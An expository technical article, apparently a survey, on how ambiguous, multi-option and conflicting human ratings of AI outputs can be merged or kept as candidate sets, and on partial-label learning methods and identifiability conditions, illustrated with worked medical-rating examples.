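# Learning from set-valued and ambiguous human ratings of AI outputs: partial labels, label noise and rater disagreement

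## How people rate AI outputs, and how a rating becomes a set of labels

People rate the text, images and other material that AI systems produce, and developers use these ratings to train and evaluate AI systems. Most methods that use ratings need one definite answer per item, such as "safe" for a chatbot's reply or "better" for one of two summaries. But raters often hedge, tick two options where the form allows it, or disagree with one another.

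Machine-learning researchers have two established ways of handling such ratings. Partial-label learning takes a set of candidate labels for each item, assumes that exactly one is true, and trains a model without anyone having marked which one. Noise models treat disagreement between raters as error with a regular pattern around one correct answer, and use the pattern to estimate that answer. Both assume that a correct answer exists, and how safe that assumption is depends partly on how the raters could answer and what the dataset's makers did with the answers.

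### What the ratings are for

A label is the category that a dataset records for an item. Suppose a chatbot has answered a medical question, and a rater can label the answer accurate, partly accurate ("partly" for short) or inaccurate. A classifier is a program that predicts an item's label, and it learns from labelled examples. The training procedure computes a loss, a number that grows as the prediction departs from the recorded label, and adjusts the classifier to reduce the loss. The procedure has access only to the recorded labels, not to the truth about each item.

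Safety filters are classifiers of this sort. For NVIDIA's *AEGIS2.0* dataset, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) gathered human judgements on conversations with language models and trained a classifier to mark prompts and replies as safe or unsafe.

Ratings also go into reward models. A reward model gives a numerical score to a chatbot's reply, and developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, describe two standard ways to train one. If raters have scored each reply from 1 to 5, the loss is the squared difference between the model's score and theirs. If raters have compared two replies, A and B, developers usually turn to the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the scores r_A and r_B into a probability that a person prefers A:

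P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the rater's choice. When r_A is two points above r_B, the model gives A a probability of 0.88, so the loss is 0.13 if the rater chose A and 2.13 if the rater chose B. The loss does not depend on how sure the rater was, so a choice made on a whim counts as much as one that every reader would make.

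The remaining use of human ratings is to check automated judges. Because human raters are slow and expensive, developers increasingly ask one language model to rate another's outputs, and they need to know whether its ratings can replace human ones. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Several people rate each item, then the evaluator merges their ratings into a single "gold" label and scores the judge by how often it matches that label.

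### Rating formats

In the simplest format, raters choose one category, such as toxic or not toxic. On an ordered scale, they choose a position between two ends. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) used a three-point scale that closely resembles the medical example above. Raters judged real chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases, and the middle value meant mostly accurate with some errors. Agreement was low on the 464 answers with two to eight raters each, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

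Raters often disagree about when to use the middle of a scale. In *A doctrine-grounded visual question answering dataset for Tactical Combat Casualty Care* (2026), two physicians and two medical students marked quoted medical answers as correct, correct with a minor problem, or incorrect. They rarely marked an answer incorrect, and they differed mostly in how often they used the minor-problem category. A rater who chooses the middle category may have found a small fault or may just be unsure, and the mark is the same in both cases.

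In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two outputs and says which is better. Some forms allow a tie. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) describes this option as uncommon in human preference datasets because a tie seems to carry no useful information about the two outputs. Raters use it often when they have it. MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons, has a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and "clearly better" at each end, and *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that ties make up 26% of MultiPref's individual judgements. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) had no tie option. Its raters chose from six steps, running from "much better" for one output to "much better" for the other, or declared neither output valid.

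A rater with no real preference then has to pick one of the replies, and "slightly better" is the obvious choice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) has some evidence that these mild preferences are unstable, even on a scale that includes a tie. Ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and they favoured the same reply in 68% of 75 cases. The "slightly better" choices were inconsistent enough that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones. Ten people is a small group, but the result fits the idea that raters often express a mild preference when they are unsure.

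All of these formats are forced choices, meaning the rater must pick exactly one option, even if one of the options is a tie. The alternative is to let raters select every option they consider reasonable for the item. Guerdan and colleagues call the selected options a response set.

Forced choices lose information that adding raters cannot restore. Suppose raters must answer yes or no to whether a comment is toxic. In one population, half the raters are sure that it is and half are sure that it is not. In another, every rater finds both answers reasonable and picks one by tossing a coin. Forced choices come out at 50% yes in both. In statistical terms, the distribution of response sets is not identifiable here, meaning that the distribution of the observed data does not fix it uniquely, however many ratings are collected. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if raters make no mistakes,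 it becomes identifiable from forced choices only when the form has a separate option for every response set a rater could hold, for example a "maybe" that always means "both yes and no are reasonable". The published version of their work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. In it, judges picked by checking against forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those picked with response sets.

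### Raters per item and the merging of votes

Usually only a few people rate each item. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, write that most researchers settle for one to five raters per item, and their simulations suggest that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten. Among preference datasets, HelpSteer3-Preference has three to five raters per comparison, and MultiPref has two crowdworkers and two people with a graduate degree in a relevant field. Two widely used collections, HH-RLHF and PRISM, have one rater per prompt according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), so they cannot capture disagreement over an item. That paper introduces an exception, the Community Alignment dataset, which has at least ten raters on each of 2,582 prompts.

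When several people rate an item, dataset makers commonly merge their answers into one before release (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*). The standard method is majority vote, which strictly means taking the option that more than half of the raters chose. In practice, the term often includes plurality vote, which takes the option with the most votes even without a majority.

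With so few raters per item, the label can depend on how votes are counted. Jha (2026) found in *Whose Gold?* that the two expert raters of a MultiPref item disagree half the time, and a tie-breaking convention then decides the "majority". Experts and crowdworkers pick opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of items, depending on the convention. Raters can also call a comparison a tie. *ResponseRank* leaves these ties out, while *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts each one as half a vote for A and half for B. If one rater prefers A and three see no difference, discarding the ties gives a unanimous vote for A, counting half votes gives A 62.5%, and a majority vote with "tie" as an option gives a tie.

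Other dataset builders remove much of the disagreement before merging the ratings. Wang and colleagues deleted every item that any rater had marked as having no valid reply. For each remaining item, they kept the three scores closest to one another, discarded the item if those scores differed by more than two steps, and otherwise rounded their average. They report very high agreement (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), which they attribute partly to this filtering, so the figure describes only the ratings that were kept. For the test set of an emotion-recognition contest, *MER 2026* (2026), three raters compared each pair of descriptions, and the organisers kept only the 380 pairs out of 1,000 that had a consensus.

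### Three routes to a set

An item's labels can be merged into one or kept together as a candidate set. A candidate set can arise in three ways, and the stored data look alike in all three cases.

A single rater may tick several options, either because they could not or would not narrow the answer further, or because they think all the ticked labels apply at once. In AEGIS2.0, for example, a conversation can belong to several hazard categories, and a threat may well be both "violence" and "harassment".

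The researcher can also pool single answers from several raters. If two people call the chatbot's medical answer accurate and a third calls it inaccurate, the pooled set is {accurate, inaccurate}, even though none of the three was unsure. Adding raters can enlarge a pooled set but never shrink it, so when there are few labels to choose from, the set quickly stops being informative. When Cecil and Freedman had people mark sections of chatbot answers as containing an error or not, the raters split on 23% of the sections that made factual claims. The pooled set for each of those sections would contain both labels and so rule out neither. Ghosh and colleagues used both voting and pooling in each record. Three language models assessed each reply, a majority vote decided whether it was safe, and the list of harms included every harm that any of the three had named.

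The last route is to read a hedge as a range. For example, a rater writes "probably fine", and the researcher records {accurate, partly}. A range on an ordered scale has no gaps, so this route would never produce {accurate, inaccurate} without "partly", whereas pooling easily does. The weakness is that the researcher, not the rater, decides how wide the range is. AEGIS2.0 has a "Needs Caution" label for ambiguous cases and notes that a system can treat it as a reason to block or as permission to go ahead.

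The way an ambiguous answer is interpreted can change which model appears to agree best with human raters. Guerdan and colleagues worked with Civil Comments, a collection of online comments where one of the answers that can be recovered from the data is "Not Toxic or Hard to Say". They did not know what share of the raters behind that answer would also have accepted "toxic", so they tried a range of values, leaving the recorded answers unchanged. Of five language models acting as judges, Claude Sonnet 3.5 came closest to the human decisions on which comments to block when that share was 20% or less. Mistral Small came closest when it was 30% or more.

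### Two medical answers

The chatbot example can now take a definite form. Three raters judge two of its answers and may tick more than one label.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | {accurate, partly} | {accurate} |
| Rater 2 | {partly} | {inaccurate} |
| Rater 3 | {partly, inaccurate} | {partly, inaccurate} |
| Union | {accurate, partly, inaccurate} | {accurate, partly, inaccurate} |
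| Intersection | {partly} | empty |
| Majority vote | partly (3 of 3) | inaccurate (2 of 3) |

The union keeps every label that any rater ticked, which for both items is every available label. The intersection keeps only the labels that all three raters ticked, which leaves "partly" on item 1 and no label on item 2. The majority vote here counts each tick as a full vote. All three rules apply a cut-off to the share of raters who ticked a label: above 0% for the union, above 50% for the majority vote, and 100% for the intersection.

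Intersection and majority give the same result on item 1. The result on item 2 is more sensitive to the method. If each rater has one vote, split evenly among the labels they ticked, "inaccurate" still leads, but with exactly half of the total, so it has a plurality and no longer a majority. Averaging gives a different result. If accurate scores 2, partly 1 and inaccurate 0, and a double tick counts as the midpoint of its two scores, the three ratings average 0.83. That rounds to "partly", a label that only one of the three raters ticked.

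Forcing each rater to pick one label could have erased the difference between the items. On item 1, rater 1 might have settled for "accurate" and rater 3 for "inaccurate". On item 2, rater 3 might have settled for "partly". Each item would then have one vote for each label, and nobody could tell from the votes that the raters of item 1 had an answer they all accepted.

Even the full sets don't resolve the disagreement on item 2. Rater 1 may have missed a mistake in the chatbot's answer, or rater 2 may have imagined one. Both may have noticed the same flaw but disagreed about whether it was serious enough to make the answer "inaccurate". Or competent doctors may give different advice on the medical question, in which case no single grade is correct.

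## Partial-label learning: the model and its training methods

Partial-label learning assumes that the second medical answer has one correct grade and that at least one rater ticked it. The training procedure must then use similar answers to infer which grade is correct.

### The formal problem

Let x be an item, such as a chatbot's answer, and let y be its true label, one of q possible labels. The training data contain x and a candidate set S but not y. Partial-label learning assumes that y belongs to S, and the other members of S are distractors. The goal is to train a classifier that predicts one label for a new item. The problem reduces to ordinary classification when every S has a single member, and an item whose S contains all q labels is effectively unlabeled.

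This goal distinguishes partial-label learning from multi-label learning, where several labels can be true of an item at once, as with the hazard categories in AEGIS2.0.

*Learning with Multiple Labels* (Jin and Ghahramani, 2002) gave an early statement of the problem. In one of its motivating cases, which resembles the rating of AI outputs, two assessors give an item different labels and the researcher doesn't know which, if either, is correct. The method pools the two labels without recording who chose which. In another case, biologists have recorded only a protein's broad superfamily, so the candidate labels are all the families within it.

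*Learning from Partial Labels* (Cour, Sapp and Taskar, 2011) uses candidate sets drawn from captions and screenplays rather than from raters. A caption lists the people in a news photograph without matching names to faces, and a screenplay lists the characters in a scene. Each face therefore gets all the listed names as its candidate set. On 16 episodes of the television series *Lost*, the paper's classifier named characters with 6% error when there were 8 possible names and 13% when there were 32.

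Later researchers have used several names for the problem, including "superset label learning". *Learnability of the Superset Label Learning Problem* (Liu and Dietterich, 2014) calls the wrong candidates "distractors". A screenplay usually lists everyone who appears, which is a good reason to expect the set of candidate names to include the true one. With human ratings, researchers have to assume that the set includes the true label.

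### Four assumptions about raters

Applying the model to human ratings takes four assumptions:

- *Single truth*: each item has one correct label, which does not depend on who rates it.
- *Coverage*: the true label is always in the candidate set.
- *Coarsening at random*: for a given item, a set is equally likely whichever of its members is the true label.
- *Common standard*: raters apply the same meaning of the labels and differ only in error.

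The formal definition includes single truth and coverage. Coarsening at random allows a training method to ignore how the sets were produced. The common standard matters when several raters contribute, because if one rater's "partly" includes answers that another would call "accurate", y means something different in each rater's data.

### How candidate sets arise

Cour and colleagues describe the data as the result of three steps. An item appears, it has a true label, and then distractors join that label to form the set:

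P(x, y, S) = P(x) × P(y | x) × P(S | x, y)

The last factor is the set-generation model. The simplest version comes from *Provably Consistent Partial-Label Learning* (2020). It excludes the set of all q labels, because that set is uninformative, and makes all the remaining sets that contain the true label equally likely:

P(S | y) = 1 / (2^(q−1) − 1) if y is in S, and 0 otherwise

With three labels, if label 1 is true, the admissible sets are {1}, {1, 2} and {1, 3}, and each has probability 1/(2² − 1) = 1/3. The paper motivates the model with an imagined procedure in which a computer draws a set at random, asks a labeller whether the correct label is in it, and keeps the set if the answer is yes.

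The uniform model doesn't describe how people tick options for themselves, and the sets in real collections are much smaller than it implies. With 12 labels, uniform sets would have 6.5 members on average. *Amortized Variational Inference for Partial-Label Learning* (Fuchs and Klein, 2025) reports an average of 2.2 for a collection of bird-song recordings with that many labels.

The other standard model is independent inclusion. Each wrong label j joins the set with its own probability r_j, regardless of which other labels have joined:

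P(S | y) = (product of r_j over the distractors in S) × (product of 1 − r_j over the labels outside S)

Suppose there are three labels, label 1 is true, and each wrong label has inclusion probability r = 0.1. The candidate set is then {1} with probability 0.81, {1, 2} with probability 0.09, {1, 3} with probability 0.09 and the full set with probability 0.01. If r is 0.5 for every wrong label and the researcher discards full sets, the result is the uniform model. *Leveraged Weighted Loss for Partial Label Learning* (Wen, Cui and colleagues, 2021) lets r differ between labels because, for a picture of a dog, "cat" is a more plausible wrong label than "truck". The highest inclusion probability of any wrong label is called the ambiguity degree, and many of the theoretical guarantees depend on it.

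When all the r_j are equal, a set's probability depends only on its size, so coarsening at random holds. It fails when the r_j differ. Suppose raters wrongly add "partly" with probability 0.4 and wrongly add "accurate" with probability 0.1. The set {accurate, partly} is then four times as likely when the answer is accurate as when it is partly accurate, and a method that assumes coarsening at random ignores this evidence.

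In neither model, as usually applied, does the choice of distractors depend on the item. But a badly worded answer may get more distractors than a clear one, even if both are accurate. Xu, Qiao and colleagues (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Partial Label Learning*, call randomly chosen distractors unrealistic for this reason. In their model, each item matches every label to some hidden degree, and wrong labels that match better are more likely to enter the set. *Decompositional Generation Process for Instance-Dependent Partial Label Learning* (2022) splits the process into two stages. One draw selects the true label, and then a separate yes-or-no draw for each wrong label determines whether it enters the set.

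Researchers usually test these methods on label sets they made themselves. Fuchs and Klein describe the common procedure, which is to train a classifier on the true labels and then add the wrong labels to which it assigns a fairly high probability. The wrong labels are therefore chosen by a classifier's probabilities, but human raters may hesitate between different labels.

### Complementary labels

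A rater who can't name the right label may still be able to rule out a wrong one. A complementary label is one the rater rejects, and the candidate set S contains all the other labels. For example, if a doctor rules out only "inaccurate" for a chatbot's answer, S is {accurate, partly}.

In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) propose using such labels to check AI systems on questions that no single expert can answer. For example, a cardiologist who cannot diagnose a patient may still be sure that the disease is not cardiovascular. For each multiple-choice question with K options, they pick one option at random and ask the specialist in that field whether it is correct. A yes gives an ordinary label, and a no gives a complementary one. Because the pick is random, when the answer is no, each wrong option has a 1/(K − 1) chance of being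 the one rejected.

These rejections are enough to estimate the AI system's accuracy without knowing any of the answers. A correct prediction never matches the rejected option, and a wrong prediction matches it with probability 1/(K − 1). If a is the share of questions on which the system avoids the rejected option, its accuracy A is

A = (K − 1) × a − (K − 2)

With four options (K = 4) and a = 0.9, the accuracy A is 0.7. It then takes 1 + (K − 2)/A complementary labels, or about 3.9 here, to estimate the accuracy as precisely as one ordinary label does.

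Without the random pick, the formula would probably overstate the accuracy. Specialists who could choose which option to reject would probably pick the most obviously wrong one, which the AI system would also seldom choose, and this would raise a.

### Averaging over the candidates

The training methods are easiest to compare on one item. Suppose a classifier assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 to a medical answer being accurate (label 1), partly accurate (label 2) and inaccurate (label 3). One rater called the answer accurate and another called it inaccurate, so S = {1, 3}. If the researcher knew the true label, the usual loss would be the negative natural logarithm of that label's probability, which is 0.69 for label 1 and 1.20 for label 3.

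The simplest method averages the two losses, giving 0.95. This is the same as training on one copy of the item for each candidate label and averaging the copies' losses.

But averaging makes the classifier learn the distractors along with the true labels. Suppose 100 very similar answers are all accurate, and raters have marked 40 as {accurate} and 60 as {accurate, partly}. If the classifier can't tell these answers apart, the averaged loss is lowest when it gives 0.7 to accurate and 0.3 to partly. Jin and Ghahramani measured this effect on small standard datasets. One random distractor per item raised the averaging method's error from 3.7% to 10.0% on a wine dataset and from 5.7% to 18.5% on a dataset of irises.

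Cour and colleagues use a classifier that gives each label a score, which can be negative. They average the candidates' scores before computing the loss, rather than averaging separate losses, and add a penalty for high scores outside the candidate set. Suppose the candidates are the true label, which scores 2, and a distractor, which scores −1. Under the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − score), their separate losses are 0 and 2, with a mean of 1. Their average score is 0.5, which gives a loss of only 0.5. Averaging the scores therefore penalises the classifier less for rejecting a distractor. Their loss is also convex when the scores are linear functions of the item's features, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

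### The minimum loss

Lv, Xu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Progressive Identification of True Labels for Partial-Label Learning* that averaging can let the false candidates outweigh the true label, and that the loss should use only one candidate if only one is true. Their minimum loss is the smallest of the candidates' losses, which here is 0.69, for label 1.

Early in training, the classifier may give the highest probability to a wrong label, and the minimum loss then keeps that label the most probable. Suppose that, for the 100 similar answers, the classifier starts by giving "partly" a slightly higher probability than "accurate". The minimum loss then counts all 60 hedged answers as "partly", and the best fit is 0.6 for "partly" and 0.4 for "accurate". "Partly" is still more probable, so the next round gives the same result, although all 100 answers are accurate. Lv and colleagues recognised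 this danger and in practice replaced the minimum with a more gradual procedure.

### Progressive reweighting

That procedure is PRODEN, short for "progressive identification". Each candidate has a weight that represents the current belief that it is the true label, and the loss is the weighted average of the candidates' losses. Training goes as follows:

1. Give all the candidates of an item the same weight, 1 divided by the size of S.
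2. Take a small batch of items and compute the weighted loss.
3. Replace each candidate's weight with its predicted probability divided by the total probability of the candidates.
4. Adjust the classifier to reduce the loss, and go on to the next batch.

In the worked example, the two candidates' probabilities sum to 0.8, so their new weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for label 1 and 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 for label 3. With these weights, the loss is 0.625 × 0.69 + 0.375 × 1.20 = 0.88.

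The 100 similar answers show why this can work. Equal weights give "accurate" a probability of 0.7, as averaging does. If the hedged answers then use 0.7 as their weight for "accurate", the next fit gives 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.82, and the one after that gives 0.89. The probability approaches 1 because the 40 precise ratings resolve the ambiguity in the other 60. Even if the hedged answers start with a weight of only 0.1 on "accurate", successive fits give 0.46, 0.68 and 0.81, and the probability keeps rising.

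Jin and Ghahramani had used the same weights in 2002 as part of the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which alternates between estimating hidden values (here, the true labels) and refitting the model to the estimates. With one random distractor per item, their error was 4.4% on the wine data and 5.2% on the iris data, close to the results with true labels. With distractors proposed by another classifier, which are harder to reject, their error on a glass dataset was 20.6%, compared with 27.7% for averaging and 9.7% with true labels.

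They also showed how to use the number of votes. If two raters called the medical answer accurate and one called it inaccurate, the researcher could multiply the predictions by 2/3 and 1/3 before computing the weights, which would become 0.77 and 0.23. In their tests, such hints helped most when the label sets were large. On the glass data, where every set contained four of the five labels, the hints cut the error from 33.5% to 12.4% when they were always right and to 16.8% when they were right 70% of the time.

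The main difference between the two algorithms is that Jin and Ghahramani's trains the classifier fully before each weight update, while PRODEN updates the weights continually. Full training can stall with a large neural network, which is flexible enough to fit each item separately. If an item has two candidate labels with initial weights of 0.5 each, the network can learn to predict exactly those values. The new weights are then the same as the old ones, so the algorithm makes no progress. When Lv and colleagues updated the weights only every 100 passes through the data, accuracy held up with a linear model but fell sharply with complex ones.

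### The loss on summed probabilities

Another approach is to ask how probable the observed set is. Under coarsening at random, P(S | x, y) has the same value, c, for every y in S. The probability of the set is therefore c times the summed probability of its members. Since c does not depend on the classifier, training can ignore it and minimise

loss = −log (sum of p_j over the labels j in S)

In the example this is −log 0.8 = 0.22. *Active Learning with Partial Feedback* (2018) points out three convenient properties of this loss. If S has one member, it is the ordinary loss. If S contains every label, it is always zero and the item has no effect on the classifier. It is also zero when the classifier puts all the probability inside S, however it divides it. For example, if the recorded label is just "dog", the loss is zero for any division of the probability among the breeds.

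Statisticians call a likelihood that ignores how the sets arose a face-value likelihood. *Ignorability for categorical data* uses this term and examines when such a likelihood leads to the same conclusions as the full one. According to *Arbor* (2026), which studies images that people labelled at different levels of detail, the summed-probability likelihood is exact under coarsening at random. This assumption fails if people always give one class a broad label but often name its sibling classes precisely.

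Something similar could happen with the medical ratings. Suppose raters tick "accurate" alone when an answer is accurate, but tick {accurate, partly} when it is only partly accurate. Every set contains the true label, so coverage holds. But a classifier that labels all these answers accurate has zero loss, even though it is wrong about every partly accurate one.

Summed probabilities and progressive reweighting train the classifier in nearly the same way, despite their different losses of 0.22 and 0.88. A neural network usually computes a score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, p_j = e^(score_j) / (sum of e^(score) over all labels). A weighted loss then pushes each label's score up or down by its weight minus its current probability. The summed loss has exactly the same effect as a weighted loss with weights of 0.625 and 0.375. The two methods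 differ only in that PRODEN's weights come from slightly earlier predictions.

*Provably Consistent Partial-Label Learning* derived both methods from the uniform model and compared them. With linear models, the two methods performed about equally well. With one deep network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the reweighting version reached 77.9% accuracy and the summed version 75.8%.

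### Leveraged weighting

The labels outside S are informative too, because under coverage they are certainly wrong. Wen and colleagues add a term for them:

loss = (weighted loss on the candidates) + β × (weighted penalty for high scores outside S)

The leverage parameter β sets the importance of the second term. The weights inside S add up to 1, and so do the weights outside it. A label outside S with a high score gets a large weight, so the penalty falls mainly on the excluded labels that the model is most likely to choose.

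To choose β, Wen and colleagues derived the loss on the true labels that their method minimises on average. For a certain class of symmetric losses, the method also encourages high scores for distractors when β = 0. This effect disappears at β = 1, and at β = 2 the method discourages high scores for distractors, especially those that often appear in the sets. The derivation assumes independent inclusion and fixed weights, although the algorithm keeps changing the weights. In experiments with β from 0 to 32, values of 1 and 2 still worked best. On CIFAR-10, with each wrong label joining the set half the time, the method reached 88.3% accuracy and PRODEN reached 86.0%.

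The table applies all five losses to the worked example. The last column shows the push on each label's score. For leveraged weighting, the penalty on label 2 is −log(1 − 0.2) and β is 1.

| Method | Weights on labels 1 and 3 | Loss | Push on labels 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.95 | 0, −0.2, +0.2 |
| Minimum loss | 1, 0 | 0.69 | +0.5, −0.2, −0.3 |
| Progressive reweighting | 0.625, 0.375 | 0.88 | +0.125, −0.2, +0.075 |
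| Summed probabilities | none set explicitly | 0.22 | +0.125, −0.2, +0.075 |
| Leveraged weighting | 0.625, 0.375 | 1.11 | +0.25, −0.4, +0.15 |

Each loss in the table has its own scale, so a lower value doesn't mean a better method. The pushes are more informative. Averaging raises label 3 until it matches label 1, while the minimum loss pushes label 3 down. Leveraged weighting only doubles the push of the two methods above it, because label 2 is the only label outside the set. With more labels outside the set, it would also change the direction of the push.

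### How an early mistake persists

Progressive reweighting raises the scores of both candidates in the example, but it raises label 1 more because label 1 already had the higher probability. After one training step of size 1, the weight on label 1 goes from 0.625 to 0.637, so the next step favors label 1 even more. If the medical answer is really inaccurate, the weight is moving toward the wrong label, and nothing in the item's own candidate set counteracts this.

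Zombori, Rissaki and colleagues (2023) prove in *Towards Unbiased Exploration in Partial Label Learning* that the summed loss with softmax leads to a winner-take-all outcome when no other training data intervene. In their illustration, a small network has 100 possible outputs and trains on a single item with three candidates. The candidate that starts with the highest probability ends up with all the probability. Which candidate starts highest depends largely on the network's random starting values. Zombori and colleagues propose a different loss, Libra-loss, which raises the candidates' probabilities without changing the ratios between them. In the example, the probabilities of labels 1 and 3 would stay at a ratio of 5 to 3 until other items favored one of them.

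Other items normally correct an early mistake, as the 40 precise ratings did for the 60 hedged ones. PRODEN also depends on a known tendency of neural networks to learn frequent patterns before they memorise individual items. If distractors vary from item to item, the true label is the frequent pattern. Raters who habitually add "partly" to be safe would make the distractor a frequent pattern too. Cour and colleagues note that no method can tell two labels apart if they always appear together.

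Distractors that depend on the item make early mistakes more likely, since the wrong label fits the item fairly well. Two methods limit the influence of suspect candidates. *Progressive Purification for Instance-Dependent Partial Label Learning* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) removes labels from the candidate sets as training proceeds, and proves that, under mild assumptions, the range of items on which the classifier is reliable keeps growing. *Reduction-based Pseudo-label Generation for Instance-dependent Partial Label Learning* (Qiao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) trains an auxiliary model with several branches, each of which leaves out certain labels. A branch trained without label 1 cannot have learned to predict it by mistake, so its predictions can help with an item on which label 1 is a plausible distractor.

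### Probabilistic methods

Some recent work shares Jin and Ghahramani's aim of estimating how probable each candidate is, and uses neural networks to make this practical on large datasets. In Fuchs and Klein's method, VIPLL, a network takes an item and its candidate set and produces a Dirichlet distribution. This is a distribution over sets of label probabilities, such as (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), so it also represents how certain those probabilities are. A second network reconstructs the item from a proposed labelling. If an image shows wings, for example, the label "bird" helps to reconstruct it, while "car" does not. Training favours labellings that allow a good reconstruction, agree with the candidate set and stay close to a prior estimate of how common each label is.

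The candidate-set part of VIPLL is again the summed probability of the set's members, multiplied by a constant. Fuchs and Klein assume that the set depends on the item only through the item's true label, yet they test the method partly on sets whose distractors depend on the item. VIPLL still had the highest average accuracy on seven of ten datasets against nine other methods. Removing the reconstruction step lowered accuracy on a dataset of handwritten digits from 80.8% to 52.9%. Both versions make the same assumption about how the sets arise, so most of the advantage on that dataset seems to come from a better model of the items.

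## When candidate sets reveal the true label

A better model of the items cannot help distinguish two different truths that would produce the same candidate sets. Whether such truths exist depends on what the researcher wants to recover.

In the simpler case, every item has one fixed label, and the researcher wants the classifier that gets every item right. In the harder case, the label is random given the item, meaning the classifier's input does not determine the label. For example, the advice "take one tablet twice a day" may be accurate for one patient and inaccurate for another who has weak kidneys. A classifier given only the advice can at best learn how often each grade is correct. Each patient's case still has one true grade, so single truth holds, but recovering the probabilities takes stronger assumptions than recovering a fixed label.

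### Fixed labels and the ambiguity degree

Liu and Dietterich analyse fixed labels under the assumption of coverage, which means that the candidate set always contains the true label. They count a "superset error" whenever a classifier predicts a label outside the set. Every superset error is therefore a real error, but a wrong prediction isn't counted if it matches a distractor in the set. Their learner picks a classifier with the fewest superset errors on the training data, and they ask when that classifier will also make few real errors.

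The answer depends on the ambiguity degree, g, which Cour and colleagues introduced:

g = the largest value of P(j is in S | x, y) over all items x, true labels y and wrong labels j

If g is 0.9, any wrong prediction on any item has at most a 90% chance of being in the candidate set. It therefore has at least a 10% chance, or 1 − g, of falling outside the set, which is a superset error. This means a classifier's superset error rate is at least (1 − g) times its real error rate. If g is below 1, a classifier that never makes a superset error never makes a real one either.

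Training data are finite, however, and a bad classifier can be lucky. Liu and Dietterich prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's real error rate is below ε once the number of training items exceeds

(4 / (θε)) × [d × (log 4d + 2 log q + log(1/(θε))) + log(1/δ) + 1], where θ = log(2/(1 + g))

Here q is the number of labels, and d is the Natarajan dimension, which measures how many different labellings the available classifiers can produce. The logarithms are natural.

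The quantity θ comes from a thought experiment in the proof, which pairs each training item with a fresh test item. When a bad classifier is wrong about exactly one item in a pair, a coin toss decides whether that item was in the training set or the test set. The mistake goes undetected with probability at most g if the item was in the training set, and with certainty if it was in the test set. The average probability is therefore at most (1 + g)/2 per pair, and these probabilities multiply over the pairs. The product shrinks faster when θ is larger.

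With no distractors, g = 0 and θ = 0.693. At g = 0.9, θ is 0.051, so the factor in front of the brackets is about 13 times as large. The logarithmic term increases the total slightly further. For three labels, d = 10 and ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 11,000 items at g = 0 and 191,000 at g = 0.9, which is 17 times as many. These are worst-case guarantees, and training may succeed with far less data. They also require that at least one of the available classifiers makes no errors.

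### A weaker condition, and one that is necessary

Because g is a maximum, one kind of item can determine its value. Suppose raters usually tick a single grade, but always tick {accurate, partly} when an answer about vaccines is accurate. Then g = 1, and the guarantee no longer holds for any topic.

Liu and Dietterich therefore give a weaker condition, the tied error condition. For each available classifier that makes any real errors, they divide its rate of superset errors by its rate of real errors. The condition requires the smallest such ratio, η, to be above zero. Since η is at least 1 − g, the condition holds whenever g is below 1, and sometimes when g equals 1.

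In the vaccine example, a classifier with a separate rule for vaccines could call all the accurate vaccine answers "partly" without making a superset error. A simpler classifier that applies one rule to all topics would repeat the mistake on other topics, where it would cause superset errors. If the learner can choose only from these simpler classifiers, η can stay above zero. This restriction gives little protection with a large neural network, which can easily learn a separate rule for each topic.

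Every theorem of this kind requires that any available classifier that makes real errors also makes some superset errors. If a classifier made real errors but no superset errors, no amount of data would give the learner grounds to reject it.

Researchers cannot calculate g or η from the ratings alone, because both involve the true labels. Cabannes, Rudi and Bach (2020), in *Structured Prediction with Partial Labelling through the Infimum Loss*, propose a condition on the candidate sets themselves. The data are "non-ambiguous" if, for every item, exactly one label appears in all the candidate sets that could occur for that item. If that label is also the best prediction for the item, the minimum loss recovers the best classifier.

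In the two medical examples from earlier, the three raters' sets for item 1 shared only the label "partly", and their sets for item 2 shared no label. More ratings of item 2 would not help, since extra sets can only shrink an intersection. An empty intersection means either that the item has no fixed label or that coverage failed because a rater left out the true label. Item 1 is less certain than it looks, because a fourth rater might tick only "accurate", which would leave its intersection empty too.

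### Two neighbouring ticks on an ordered scale

An ordered scale can raise g to 1 even when the candidate sets are small. Suppose raters always tick two neighbouring grades, one of which is correct. The grade "accurate" has only one neighbour, "partly", so an accurate answer always gets {accurate, partly}. Likewise, an inaccurate answer always gets {partly, inaccurate}. A classifier that labels every answer "partly" therefore never makes a superset error.

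A longer scale has the same problem at its ends. On a scale from 1 to 5, an item whose true grade is 1 always gets {1, 2}, and one whose true grade is 5 always gets {4, 5}. A classifier can therefore label every 1 as 2 and every 5 as 4 without detection. Items in the middle are safer because no distractor is always present. If the true grade is 3, raters sometimes tick {2, 3} and sometimes {3, 4}.

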